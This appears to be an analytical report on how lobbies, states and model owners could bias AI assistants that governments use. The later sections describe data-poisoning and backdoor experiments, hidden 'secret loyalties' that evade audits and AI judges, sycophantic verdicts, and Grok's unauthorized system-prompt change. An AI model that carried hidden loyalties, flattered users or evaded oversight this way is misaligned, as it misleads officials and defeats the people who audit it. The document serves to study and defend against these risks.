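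Loi registered the design of a larger follow-up study in advance. The study collected 2,976 ratings from five chat models and a separate evaluation system, each in a fresh request, and attributed opposing arguments to the same two sources. If a model just trusted one source more, that source's name would raise the scores of both arguments equally. GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored an argument based on national security 0.36 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.64 when it was attributed to College Republicans. It scored a civil-rights argument almost the same under both names, at 0.74 and 0.72 respectively.

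The effect depends on how well the name matches the argument. Two Claude models also showed gaps that varied with the argument on German and Swiss topics, while GPT-4o showed very little difference on any pair. A lobby exploiting this would do best with a respected name that readers expect to make the argument, because an unexpected name can raise or lower the score.

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), an earlier test of four models, found a far bigger swing. According to Loi, a statement supporting Taiwan's independence got 85% agreement with no source given and 0% when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China".

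Loi doesn't conclude that models should ignore names. Officials can't check every claim, and who makes a claim is evidence about whether to believe it. The fault lies in mixing up two judgements, so that doubt about whether the campaign group wrote the text lowers the score for how strong the argument is.

The source credited with an answer seems to matter less when the question has a right answer. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), crediting a proposed answer to the model itself instead of another source raised the answer's rating by only 0.10 points on a 1-to-7 scale. Wrong answers were corrected every time under both labels. Whether to exempt data centres from a tax has no right answer to check against, so an official asking that question has less protection.

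### Questions that reveal the hoped-for answer

An official's question can tilt the answer even when all the documents are balanced, because the assistant may agree with the user. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) attributes the same wrong answer to either a verified expert source or a user who claims expertise, and concludes that deferring to an expert and agreeing with the user are not interchangeable. A department that tests its assistant for one of these weaknesses still needs to test for the other.

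In AlgorithmWatch's test with the offices of two German politicians, each office got the verdict that matched its own opinion. The prompt explains part of this reversal. Both offices wanted help sharpening their testimony, and the analyst told the model to be "maximally helpful to this recipient". A human speechwriter with those instructions might have slanted both replies too. But the analyst also asked for an evidence-based assessment in each reply, and that assessment flipped between the two offices.

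The analyst requested both replies in one prompt, so anyone reading the full output would notice the contradiction. Each office would receive only its own reply and so would miss it. Some of the training material AlgorithmWatch reviewed advises officials to tell the chatbot who a briefing is for, which is the kind of detail that changed in this test.

The model's verdict didn't flip in every test, and sometimes its reply included a note that the prompt presumed an answer. The tests show that a plausible prompt can reverse a verdict, but they give no overall rate and can't be used to estimate how often that happens in a ministry.

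Sycophancy by itself is an accidental bias, but an interested party can exploit it without touching the software, by influencing the person who asks. For example, a data-centre lobbyist might regularly brief a minister's advisers on the jobs an exemption would create. When the advisers then ask the assistant how best to explain the job gains, its answer looks like independent confirmation. If several officials have had the same briefing, their chatbots may all give similar answers, and AlgorithmWatch warns that this kind of convergence can look like consensus.

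### How governments use AI to read public comments

Public consultations bring in more text than any official could read. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that one American air-quality rule drew 700,000 comments. American agencies must respond to every significant comment, according to a post in the Yale Journal on Regulation. A summary of the comments that misses an argument can therefore cause legal trouble.

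At least seven federal agencies report using AI to help analyse comments (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, *DOCKET*, 2026). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative tool for this (SEJ, *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*). The Environmental Protection Agency has said it may use AI to help read and answer comments (Chemnick, *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal*, 2025). Canada used an in-house system to translate and summarise more than 11,000 comments on its AI strategy (Canadian Press, *Ottawa using AI to review public comments on its national AI strategy*, 2025).

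Britain has published detailed tests of two such tools, Consult and CAT. Both draw up a list of themes from the responses, let officials edit it, and then label each response with the themes it mentions. The tests compare the tools' labels with labels assigned by people, using an F1 score, which falls when themes are missed or wrongly added and equals 1 when the two sets match. The Consult results come from French, Ryall and colleagues (2026), *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report*, and Incubator for AI (2025), *Consult Evaluation*. The CAT results come from Department for Transport (2025), *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation*.

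| Tool and material | Did people see the tool's labels before giving their own? | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Consult, Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures | Yes | 0.76 |
| Consult, British consultation on disability benefits | Yes | 0.82 |
| CAT, development tests | No | 0.75 |
| CAT, live consultations | Yes | 0.93 |

Consult's score of 0.82 in the benefits test may be inflated, even though two human reviewers agreed with each other at only 0.71. The reviewers started from Consult's labels, which were easiest to leave unchanged, and spent a median of 19 seconds on each response. CAT scored much higher when people corrected its work than when they labelled the responses independently, which suggests that starting from a system's labels raises its score. But the two CAT tests used different questions, so the gap may partly have other causes.

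Human checking is also becoming lighter. The UK government has announced that it will use Consult on major consultations without officials reviewing every response, though they will still review the themes. The transport department treats checking CAT's individual labels as optional and concentrates on the list of themes. That focus seems right, because CAT working alone found only about 75% of the themes that people had found.

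Models differ most in the themes they assign to public comments. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 1,260 comments about a rule on which foods shops must stock to accept food stamps. The models identified whether a comment supported or opposed the rule with 91% to 96% accuracy. When they had to choose from an expert's list of themes, their accuracy ranged from 41% to 70%. When they created their own themes, all four agreed on only 1.4% of the comments. For example, one model labelled a convenience-store worker's complaint "inventory waste", while another labelled it "small business impact". Both labels are fair, but a minister might respond to them differently.

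Small technical settings can also change the result. In *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026), an audit of environmental rulemaking, the software at first cut comments off after 1,400 characters. Raising the limit to 5,000 changed the ratio of opposition to support by 3.8%. The error was small, but a cut-off like this removes text only from the longest submissions.

Officials themselves can be the interested party. In 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency asked ChatGPT to say in under 120 characters whether humanities grants involved the diversity programmes they wanted to cut. Jonathan Walter, a civil rights lawyer, warned in GovExec's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) that officials could just as easily tell a model to ignore every public comment that mentions race. No agency is known to have done this.

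Using AI as an index is safer. An interviewee in slides by Erickson (2026) uses it to find where letters discuss a subject and then reads the letters. A bad index can still leave out a passage, but it doesn't attribute to anyone something they didn't write.

### What mass-produced comments could do to a summary

Suppose 1,000 people answer the consultation on the data-centre exemption: 600 mention household electricity bills, 300 mention jobs and 100 mention water use. A lobby then uses a language model to write 2,000 more responses about jobs, each in different words. The share of responses mentioning jobs rises from 30% to 77%, while bills fall from 60% to 20% and water use from 10% to about 3%. The Incubator for AI's evaluation excluded themes below 5% from its comparison of rankings because they matter less to the overall picture.

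Every label in this example is correct. An accuracy test would find nothing wrong with the tool, because the fault is in the responses.

Organised campaigns are much older than language models, but they used to be easier to spot. An American consultation on internet regulation in 2017 drew about 25 million comments, many from campaigns that gave supporters a template. Spangher and colleagues reduce the effect of such campaigns by grouping comments with nearly identical text. That method will miss comments that a model has written separately, each in different words.

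The best-documented suspicious campaign of this kind targeted Southern California's regional air-quality board. In June 2025 the board voted 7–5 against a plan to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 opposing emails through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-written advocacy letters (*AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times report carried by GovTech). Staff contacted about 175 of the senders. Only five replied, and three of them said they had not written to the board (*Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, Planning Magazine).

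Three out of five is alarming, but a sample of five is far too small to show what share of the 20,000 emails was fake. It also isn't clear how the campaign used AI. Insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote, but a federal prosecutor had also threatened to sue, and the campaign's organiser said almost 40 local governments opposed the plan.

Britain received more suspected bot responses, but they did less harm. The health department classed 90,835 of the 118,756 responses to its 2023 consultation on smoking and vaping as coming from bots, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026). Nearly all of these opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. The department excluded them, and the ban went ahead. Nobody has identified the sender, and the researchers who studied the episode could not check the department's classification.

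A much simpler program could have submitted these responses, though news reports attributed them to AI bots. The flagged responses contained only multiple-choice answers, and all but two answered exactly three questions. A campaign that wrote varied answers to every question would be much harder to filter out. Neither episode shows an AI summary failing, since the reports describe pressure on a board in one case and a successful filter in the other.

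The National Academy of Public Administration argues that fake comments have mostly been a problem in very prominent cases, and that AI could make volume matter less because a good summary draws attention to substantive points. The second argument is fair for tools that list arguments, since 2,000 letters making the same claim about jobs would take up one line. But Consult's dashboard shows how often each theme appears, so volume still matters there. A language model can also produce 2,000 different technical objections, and an American agency would have to work out which were significant enough to need an answer.

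Filtering can also exclude real people who use AI to help them write. A California bill, SB 1159, would let public agencies ignore AI-generated comments, according to Planning Magazine. If an agency can't tell a fabricated letter from one that a resident wrote with a chatbot's help, it may throw out both. An interested party that expected to lose a consultation could exploit this by sending fake comments for the other side.

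## Can a state or lobby shape what the model learns in training?

Text in the training data can affect any answer the model gives, in every ministry that uses the model, whereas a submission or a planted web page affects only the answers that draw on it. Officials also see no source they could check. But such text is hard to plant, because it has to get through several rounds of copying and filtering before the model is trained on it.

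A government that controls its country's newspapers has an advantage in shaping what models learn, because it fills the web with its own views and developers collect them along with everything else. The evidence for this general influence is much stronger than the evidence for influence from text planted to change a model's answers.

### How web pages become training data

Many developers start with Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web. Its software visits sites and saves their pages, about 2 billion in each monthly release, according to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). Researchers and companies then turn the releases into cleaner collections, such as CulturaX, which contains 6.3 trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes).

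Data cleaning removes most of the planted material. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured how much by tracking planted reader comments through the filters of an open dataset called Dolma 3. They put the comments into saved copies of web pages to avoid vandalising real sites. Software extracted the plain text from each page, dropped pages that were too short, too repetitive or not in English, and scored the rest for quality.

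About 3.4% of the pages had a comment section. On those pages, 71.9% of the planted comments survived the extraction of plain text, and 5.5% of what remained passed all the filters. Together, these rates give a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page reaches the training data. To place 250 pages, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages, or post about 6,300 comments if it could identify pages with comment sections. A simple program could do that. But the estimate assumes that every comment section accepts the comment and that no moderator deletes it.

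A lobby can publish text on its own website instead of planting it in other sites' comment sections. The quality filter does little to stop dishonest text, because it scores how a page is written, not whether it is true. Ordinary comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, only slightly more often than planted ones. A lobby can also test its pages against the public filters before publishing them. Commercial developers mostly keep their filters secret, so outsiders don't know how much harder those are to pass.

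### How state-controlled news changes a model's answers

*State media control influences large language models*, a 2026 *Nature* paper by Waight, Yang and colleagues, combines six studies of general influence, most of them about China. The researchers gathered 530,694 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They call this material state-coordinated media.

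| What the researchers did | What they found | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compared 189 million Chinese-language pages in CulturaX with the state-coordinated articles | 3.1 million pages (1.64%) shared long runs of wording with them | The text is in a public training set |
| 2. Gave commercial models the first half of 1,000 distinctive 20-word phrases from the articles | The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them | Commercial models have probably trained on the text |
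| 3. Trained an open model, Llama 2 13B, on more scripted news | After 6,400 articles, its answers favoured China's government more than the original model's did almost 80% of the time | Cause, in one small model |
| 4. Asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, and had nine people compare the answers blind | For questions about China, they picked the Chinese-prompted answer as more favourable 75.3% of the time | The language of the question changes the answer, but not why |
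| 5. Repeated the language comparison with real users' questions | The answers to Chinese prompts were again more favourable | The same, for realistic questions |
| 6. Compared answers in English and in the national language for 37 countries | The less free the press, the more the national-language answers favoured the government | Correlation |

The 3.1 million pages are about 41 times as many as CulturaX has from Chinese-language Wikipedia. That ratio exaggerates the gap because it compares state wording on any website with pages from Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, the ratio was still 12. Among pages that mention particular political leaders or institutions, up to 24% matched state-coordinated text.

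Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, so a developer that excluded all of those sites would still keep most of them. "Large language models separate the message from the messenger," Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, said in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026). Neither the copied page nor the model's answer would show where the wording came from.

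The Llama 2 experiment is the only one of the six studies that changed the training data and measured the effect on the answers. The researchers gave copies of the model extra training on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, or random web pages. All three made the answers more favourable to the government, but scripted news had the strongest effect. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democratic country. The copy trained on 64,000 random pages still called it an autocratic state.

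The experiment shows that state-scripted text can change a model's politics, but it doesn't show how much such text has changed a commercial model's. Llama 2's earlier training included very little Chinese, and the new text came near the end of training, when it probably has more influence. In a commercial model's training data, the same articles would be scattered among trillions of other tokens. The 80% figure also measures only how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much.

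The language comparisons have a different weakness, which is that people may write more warmly about their country in their own language whether or not the state controls the press. The 37-country study counts against this explanation, because in the countries with the freest press the national-language answers were about as favourable as the English ones, or less so. But unfree countries differ from free ones in many other ways. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that, across nine models and 24 issues, changing the language of a question was particularly effective at changing a model's stance. This is consistent with an influence from training data, but it isn't evidence for state media in particular. The best argument for state media is that it explains all six results, while the alternatives explain one or two each.

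Companies had retired most of the paper's models by the time it came out, so the researchers repeated three of the studies on newer ones. Their *Model Audit* covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese. The link with press freedom also held in the *Cross-National Audit*. Newer models completed more of the memorised phrases too, but *Memorization Evidence* reports that they received a new instruction to continue the text without comment, which may account for part of the increase. Nobody outside the companies can repeat the training experiment on a commercial model, so the causal evidence still comes from Llama 2 and a replication on its successor, Llama 3.1.

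The rerun also showed a limit of comparing a model's answers across languages. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, had only a small gap between its Chinese and English answers because the English ones already strongly favoured China. An official who asked it each question in both languages might conclude that it was balanced. The *Cross-Model Audit* avoids this mistake by comparing different models' answers in the same language, and it found DeepSeek V4 Pro the most favourable to China in both languages. That lean could come from the model's training data or from its developer's later choices.

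As far as anyone knows, the general influence of state media isn't capture, because capture must be deliberate and the state wrote its scripts for newspaper readers. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models' output in the past, but predicts that they will try.

The studies' questions also covered leaders and institutions, not taxes or energy. Officials whose own government controls the press are the most exposed to this kind of bias, because they ask their questions in the language that press dominates. An official in Turkmenistan who asks in Turkmen how well a ministry works may get a more favorable answer than a foreigner who asks in English, so the government's control of the press could mislead its own officials.

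### State media from 136 countries

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extended the search beyond China in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. They extracted 118 million state media articles in 114 languages from FineWeb, another filtered version of Common Crawl, and labelled each outlet as editorially independent, like the BBC, or controlled, like Russia's RT. In the English data, controlled outlets supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025.

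This sounds like a flood of propaganda, but state media of both kinds fell from 0.36% of all English pages to 0.19% over the same period. Multiplying the shares shows what happened:

| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled state media | about 0.14% | about 0.18% |
| Independent state media | about 0.22% | about 0.01% |

Controlled outlets barely grew as a share of the web, while independent ones almost disappeared from the data. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change after 2024 to publishers opting out of web crawling. A public broadcaster may have good reasons not to let AI companies use its work for free, but opting out gives outlets that allow crawling a larger share of the data. The exact percentages depend on the labels, which describe each outlet as it was in 2025. With labels from 2022, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82%.

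State media matter much more in languages with little other writing online. They supply 17.8% of all pages in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian, and controlled outlets account for just under 60% of those pages in both languages. In Chinese they supply only 0.2%, compared with the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. The two results are compatible because Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own sites, while the higher figure also includes copies elsewhere. If other countries' state media get copied as much as China's, Li and colleagues' shares for 136 countries are large underestimates.

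Li and colleagues tested the effect of these articles through retrieval rather than training. They gave four models state media articles to read and asked which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. The articles moved the answers towards the claims of the country that published them. English-language articles, which governments write mainly for foreigners, had the strongest effect. When the models received articles from all the countries that claimed a territory, their answers were more consistent across languages.

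The researchers also report that models gave less factual answers after reading state media. Agreement with Wikipedia fell in eight of 16 set-ups and rose in two, whereas retrieving Wikipedia articles raised it in seven of eight. That comparison is unfair to state media because Wikipedia was also the answer key. The models were also old, and included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. The experiment adds to the evidence that planted sources can skew retrieval, but it doesn't show what the same articles do in training.

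When a chatbot can search the web, tests of the finished product often can't show whether it learned a false claim in training or read it just before answering. Lin and Blachez (2026) report in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* that 11 chatbots repeated false pro-China claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English, but these rates don't distinguish between the two sources.

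### Text planted to reach the models

DFRLab searched Common Crawl for pages from known propaganda operations. It found 37 English-language pages from the Pravda network in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even if a single monthly Common Crawl release contained all 40,000 pages, they would make up only 0.002% of it before any filtering.

DFRLab's claim that this material "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy is far too confident for widely covered subjects. It is more plausible for data voids, where chatbots' searches also turned up Pravda's pages.

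DFRLab tested whether propaganda had reached a real model by giving Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening of an article and checking whether it could produce the rest. It used a version without the later tuning, because tuning can hide what a model has memorised. The test also covered Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian campaign, and Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names.

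| Material | What Common Crawl had | Could the model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| An RT article on supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| Doppelgänger's site Reliable Russian News | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| Glassbridge news pages | Empty pages | No |
| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release | Full text | Yes, almost word for word |
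| English-language Pravda pages | About 40,000 by November 2025 | Mostly too recent to test |

Glassbridge failed to get its text into Common Crawl because its news pages load the text with JavaScript, code that runs in a visitor's browser, and Common Crawl doesn't run it. An operation that knew this could easily fix its pages. Graf and colleagues found that online adverts similarly fail as a way to plant text, because the advert's content doesn't appear in the text that the crawler saves.

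Doppelgänger's failure is harder to interpret. DFRLab concludes that getting into the archive doesn't guarantee getting into a model, which is true because developers filter what they take. But a model can learn from a page without being able to recite it. Models memorise only a small part of their training data, mainly text that appears repeatedly, and the RT article had many copies. Even if a model can recite the RT article, it may not present the article's claims as true when an official asks about laboratories in Ukraine.

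### What 250 documents can do

DFRLab supports its warning with the finding that 250 malicious documents are enough to compromise even a very large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) reported this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They planted a backdoor, a trained-in behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present. Each planted document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then a string of random tokens. Models trained on these documents learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behaved normally.

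The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250. It worked equally well on models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to attack.

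This doesn't show that 250 documents can change a model's answers about a tax. The trigger phrase had no established meaning, so no other training data taught the model to respond to it differently. But 250 pages in favour of the data-centre exemption would compete with everything else people have written about data centres and tax. The slant would also have to appear in answers to ordinary questions, because no official will type a lobby's secret phrase. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive tuning.

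A data void, such as a bill that only its sponsors have written about, could resemble their experiment more closely, but nobody seems to have tested this. Even then, to help the sponsors, the model would have to learn an argument and bring it up at the right time, not just produce gibberish.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, came closer to planting an opinion. They trained models to prefer one product to another, such as HP printers to Epson ones, whenever a user compared the two. The preference appeared without a trigger and was still measurable after tuning. But the planted text made up 0.1% of the training data, which would be 6.3 billion tokens in a collection the size of CulturaX.

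Israel's Hanover Institute published 560,000 words in nine days, or about 750,000 tokens at the typical four tokens per three words. It would have to publish about 8,000 times as much to reach 6.3 billion tokens. But the researchers planted 100 comparisons at once, so a single preference might need only a hundredth of that, or about 80 times Hanover's output. A state or a large industry could afford that, though filtering would remove much of the text.

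Experiments contradict DFRLab's additional claim that a full retrain is the only fix once harmful content has entered a model. Souly and colleagues weakened one of their backdoors, a phrase that made the model switch from English to German, by training the model further on clean text. Graf and colleagues planted preferences between Boeing and Airbus, and between Pfizer and Moderna. Ordinary tuning, which was not meant to remove these preferences, left about 40% of the effect in their smallest model and less than 15% in one with 709 million parameters.

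DFRLab is right that training data are harder to clean up than search results. A developer can block a website from retrieval in minutes, but it can't delete one article from a finished model. Further training may remove only part of the effect, as it did in all of these experiments. A developer that doesn't know about the planted text also has no particular reason to train against it.

### What companies and think tanks could do

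There is little evidence on whether corporate or think-tank text shapes what models learn. Nobody appears to have traced a lobby's writing into a commercial model and shown that it changed the model's policy advice. The experiments with printers, aircraft and vaccines show that a model can learn a commercial preference, but the models were small and the researchers added the text directly to the training data.

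Paid corporate text reaches large models. DFRLab got Llama 3.1 405B to recall phone numbers and web addresses from press releases that advertisers had paid to publish on Glassbridge's sites. This shows that such releases can pass a major developer's filters, but not that they influence anything the model says beyond a company's contact details.

The most relevant evidence on privately owned text concerns Grokipedia, the online encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small open model received extra training on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, then debated politics with simulated users. The version trained on Wikipedia ended up adopting left-leaning users' views more often than right-leaning users' views, by 13.1 percentage points,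 while the version trained on Grokipedia favored right-leaning users' views by 1.2 points.

Because only the text differed, this is good evidence that one company's publication can change a model's politics. But the dose was concentrated, as with the scripted news in the Llama 2 experiment. The result isn't evidence that Grokipedia has changed the politics of any commercial model, or that xAI wrote it for that purpose.

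*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) estimated how far the training data of three open models supported or opposed eight policy positions, such as more social welfare or tighter migration rules, and compared this with the models' own answers. The two matched closely, with a correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. Most of the models had these leanings before tuning, which suggests that the leanings came from the original training text. But the study covers only eight issues, and a correlation can't show what would happen if someone added more text on one side. Left-leaning documents were more common than right-leaning ones in every dataset, but there is no sign that any interested party arranged this bias.

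A lobby that wants to win a vote this year would do better to target what a model retrieves than what it learns in training. Text meant for training has to be collected by a crawler and pass filters that the lobby can't see, and the lobby can't check the result until the next model is released. An industry that expects to fight the same tax for a decade can wait that long. It also wouldn't have to write anything extra, because the pages it publishes for search engines can end up in Common Crawl too.

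The language a lobby publishes in may matter more than how much it spends. Waight and colleagues expect institutions to have the most influence when they publish a lot, repeat the same phrasing and write in a language that has little other text and is used mostly in one country. A trade association can publish a lot and repeat its phrasing in any language. In English, its pages on data centres would be mixed with text from every other country that has debated them, but in Estonian they might make up most of the text on the subject.

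## Could the model's owner, or a government with power over the owner, build in a preference?

A company that owns a model can train it further, rewrite its instructions or change where it searches, and then test the effect at once. It doesn't have to plant text that someone else's filters might remove. A government can get some of the same influence without owning a model if the developer needs its contracts or fears its regulators.

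An owner could almost certainly build in a preference, but there is much less evidence that any has done so on purpose.

### What the owner can change and what outsiders can see

A developer can tune a model and set its system prompt and retrieval. The developer may also write a behaviour specification, a document describing how the model should act, and use it in training.

The table lists these means from most to least visible. The examples are hypothetical and involve a vendor that owns data centres.

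| Means | What outsiders can see | How the vendor could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour specification | The whole text, if the developer publishes it | Add a principle that answers on tax should give weight to investment |
| System prompt | The text, if the operator publishes it or the model repeats it on request | Add a line that treats the industry's job forecasts as reliable |
| Retrieval settings | The sources that an answer cites, but not those that the settings excluded | Rank an industry institute above a consumer group |
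| Tuning data and raters | Almost nothing except the model's answers | Tell raters to mark down answers that call the exemption a subsidy |

A published specification only describes what the developer wants, so someone still has to test whether the model behaves that way. The system prompt has a more direct effect on answers, but outsiders have to trust that the published version is complete and current. If the retrieval settings leave out the consumer group's study, only an official who already knows the study exists will notice.

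Most tuning data are private, and Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet them less carefully than text from the public web. They worry particularly about executives, who can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need.

Even an inspector with the tuning data might miss a preference hidden in them. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment called Phantom Transfer. Researchers told one model to love the United Kingdom and had it respond to ordinary requests. They removed every overt reference to the country and trained other models, including GPT-4.1, on what remained. Those models still favoured the UK. An AI judge given a full description of the attack couldn't identify the samples that caused this.

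### Open bias, backdoors and secret loyalties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without operators, auditors or users knowing. Kwon and colleagues call this actor the principal, which could be a state, a company or one executive. Their summary, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally.

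Kwon and colleagues describe secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty affects the model's behaviour. Action breadth runs from one fixed response to anything the model judges useful to the principal. For a model loyal to the data-centre industry, the extremes would look like this:

| | Fixed response | The model works out what would help |
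|---|---|---|
| **Narrow cue** | When a question names the exemption bill, the model gives one inflated jobs figure | When a question names the bill, the model argues for it in whatever way suits the reader |
| **Any conversation** | The model recommends the industry's institute on every subject | The model looks for ways to help the industry in every task, including meeting notes |

A standard backdoor, such as the one Souly's team used to make models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, belongs in the top-left cell because the attacker chooses both the cue and the response in advance. An attacker who builds in a broad loyalty chooses only the goal, so there may be no fixed phrase or response for anyone to find.

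Open bias differs from both because it is not hidden. If a model's maker stated in the behaviour specification that the model favoured the maker's industry, a ministry could buy another model. Kwon and colleagues think that public scrutiny, market pressure and regulation may be able to deal with such cases, whereas secret loyalties need technical defences.

Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic ideological bias the least worrying kind of tampering, because evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking about politically sensitive topics. That seems right for a model that praises the Chinese Communist Party. Such testing is less likely to find a bias towards the vendor's commercial interests, because an evaluator's list of sensitive topics will probably include abortion and Taiwan but not electricity tax for data centres.

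### Whether current models are capable enough

Banerjee and Aarne use "sophisticated secret loyalty" only for a model that schemes on an attacker's behalf across many situations without a trigger, as in the bottom-right cell. They say current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to do this, but that models may develop them in the near future.

Newer experiments have produced only narrower loyalties. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open Chinese model, to push users towards extreme, harmful acts in favour of a particular politician. The models did this only under narrow conditions and otherwise behaved like normal assistants. The largest had 32 billion parameters, so a narrow loyalty doesn't require an advanced model. Kwon and colleagues still consider it an open question whether current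 methods can produce a broad loyalty.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (Banerjee, May 2026) sets three conditions for a secret loyalty that could cause a catastrophe. The principal, meaning whoever the model is loyal to, must be able to train the loyalty without strange side effects, the model must be able to hide it, and the model must have the ability and position to help the principal substantially. Banerjee considers the first condition now met or nearly met, and expects the third to hold once AI systems can do AI research on their own. The second is the least certain, because developers can monitor a model's written reasoning and cut off its private channels in a way that nobody can with a human spy.

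Those conditions concern disasters such as a coup. Slanting a tax briefing requires much less, because any model that can write the briefing can also slant it. A ministry can therefore take little reassurance from the view that models can't yet scheme.

A commenter on the LessWrong post goes further, arguing that a single sentence in a prompt could make a model act for a well-known organisation, because the model has already learned the organisation's aims. The post's author replied that getting a model to pursue a goal reliably by poisoning its training data is harder than prompting it. Both may be right, but the difficulty mostly affects outsiders, because an owner can write the prompt and produce as many training examples as it needs.

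### Grok and Elon Musk

On 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification", according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

Whoever changed Grok in May 2025 had got around xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. After the May incident, it promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to add checks and round-the-clock monitoring. But *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out that the company didn't disclose who had made the change or how.

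So somebody made the change deliberately, but nobody outside the company knows on whose behalf. People noticed it because the subject came up in answers to unrelated questions. An instruction that affected only questions about South African land reform would have been much harder to spot.

Two months later, users found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. In the blog post *Grok*, Willison (2025) reproduced this on the first attempt by asking Grok whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and requesting a one-word answer. Grok searched X, Musk's social network, for his posts on the conflict and answered "Israel". In another user's test, Grok looked for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine".

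The system prompt didn't mention Musk, and it told Grok to search for sources from all sides of a controversy. Willison's best guess was that Grok could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner, so it drew on Musk's views when asked for its own. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran several searches and set out arguments for both sides in a table.

xAI soon gave much the same explanation and added a line telling Grok to rely on its own analysis. The company said that following Musk was not its desired policy and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025).

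xAI had an obvious interest in calling this an accident. Musk had also openly tried to make Grok a challenger to what he sees as the industry's "woke" orthodoxy, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025). But the evidence favours an accident, because anyone who wanted Grok to follow Musk secretly would hardly have let it show users its searches for his posts.

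If a ministry's assistant treated its vendor's public positions as a guide, it might favour the data-centre exemption without any instruction to do so. The bias would be accidental at first, but it would become capture if the vendor found out and left it in place because it was good for business.

Newer versions of Grok and OpenAI's GPT lean strongly in opposite directions when they have to choose a candidate. In October 2026, Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked both models whom to vote for in almost 500 American races and told them to name one candidate. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, while GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97% (Sizov 2026, *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*).

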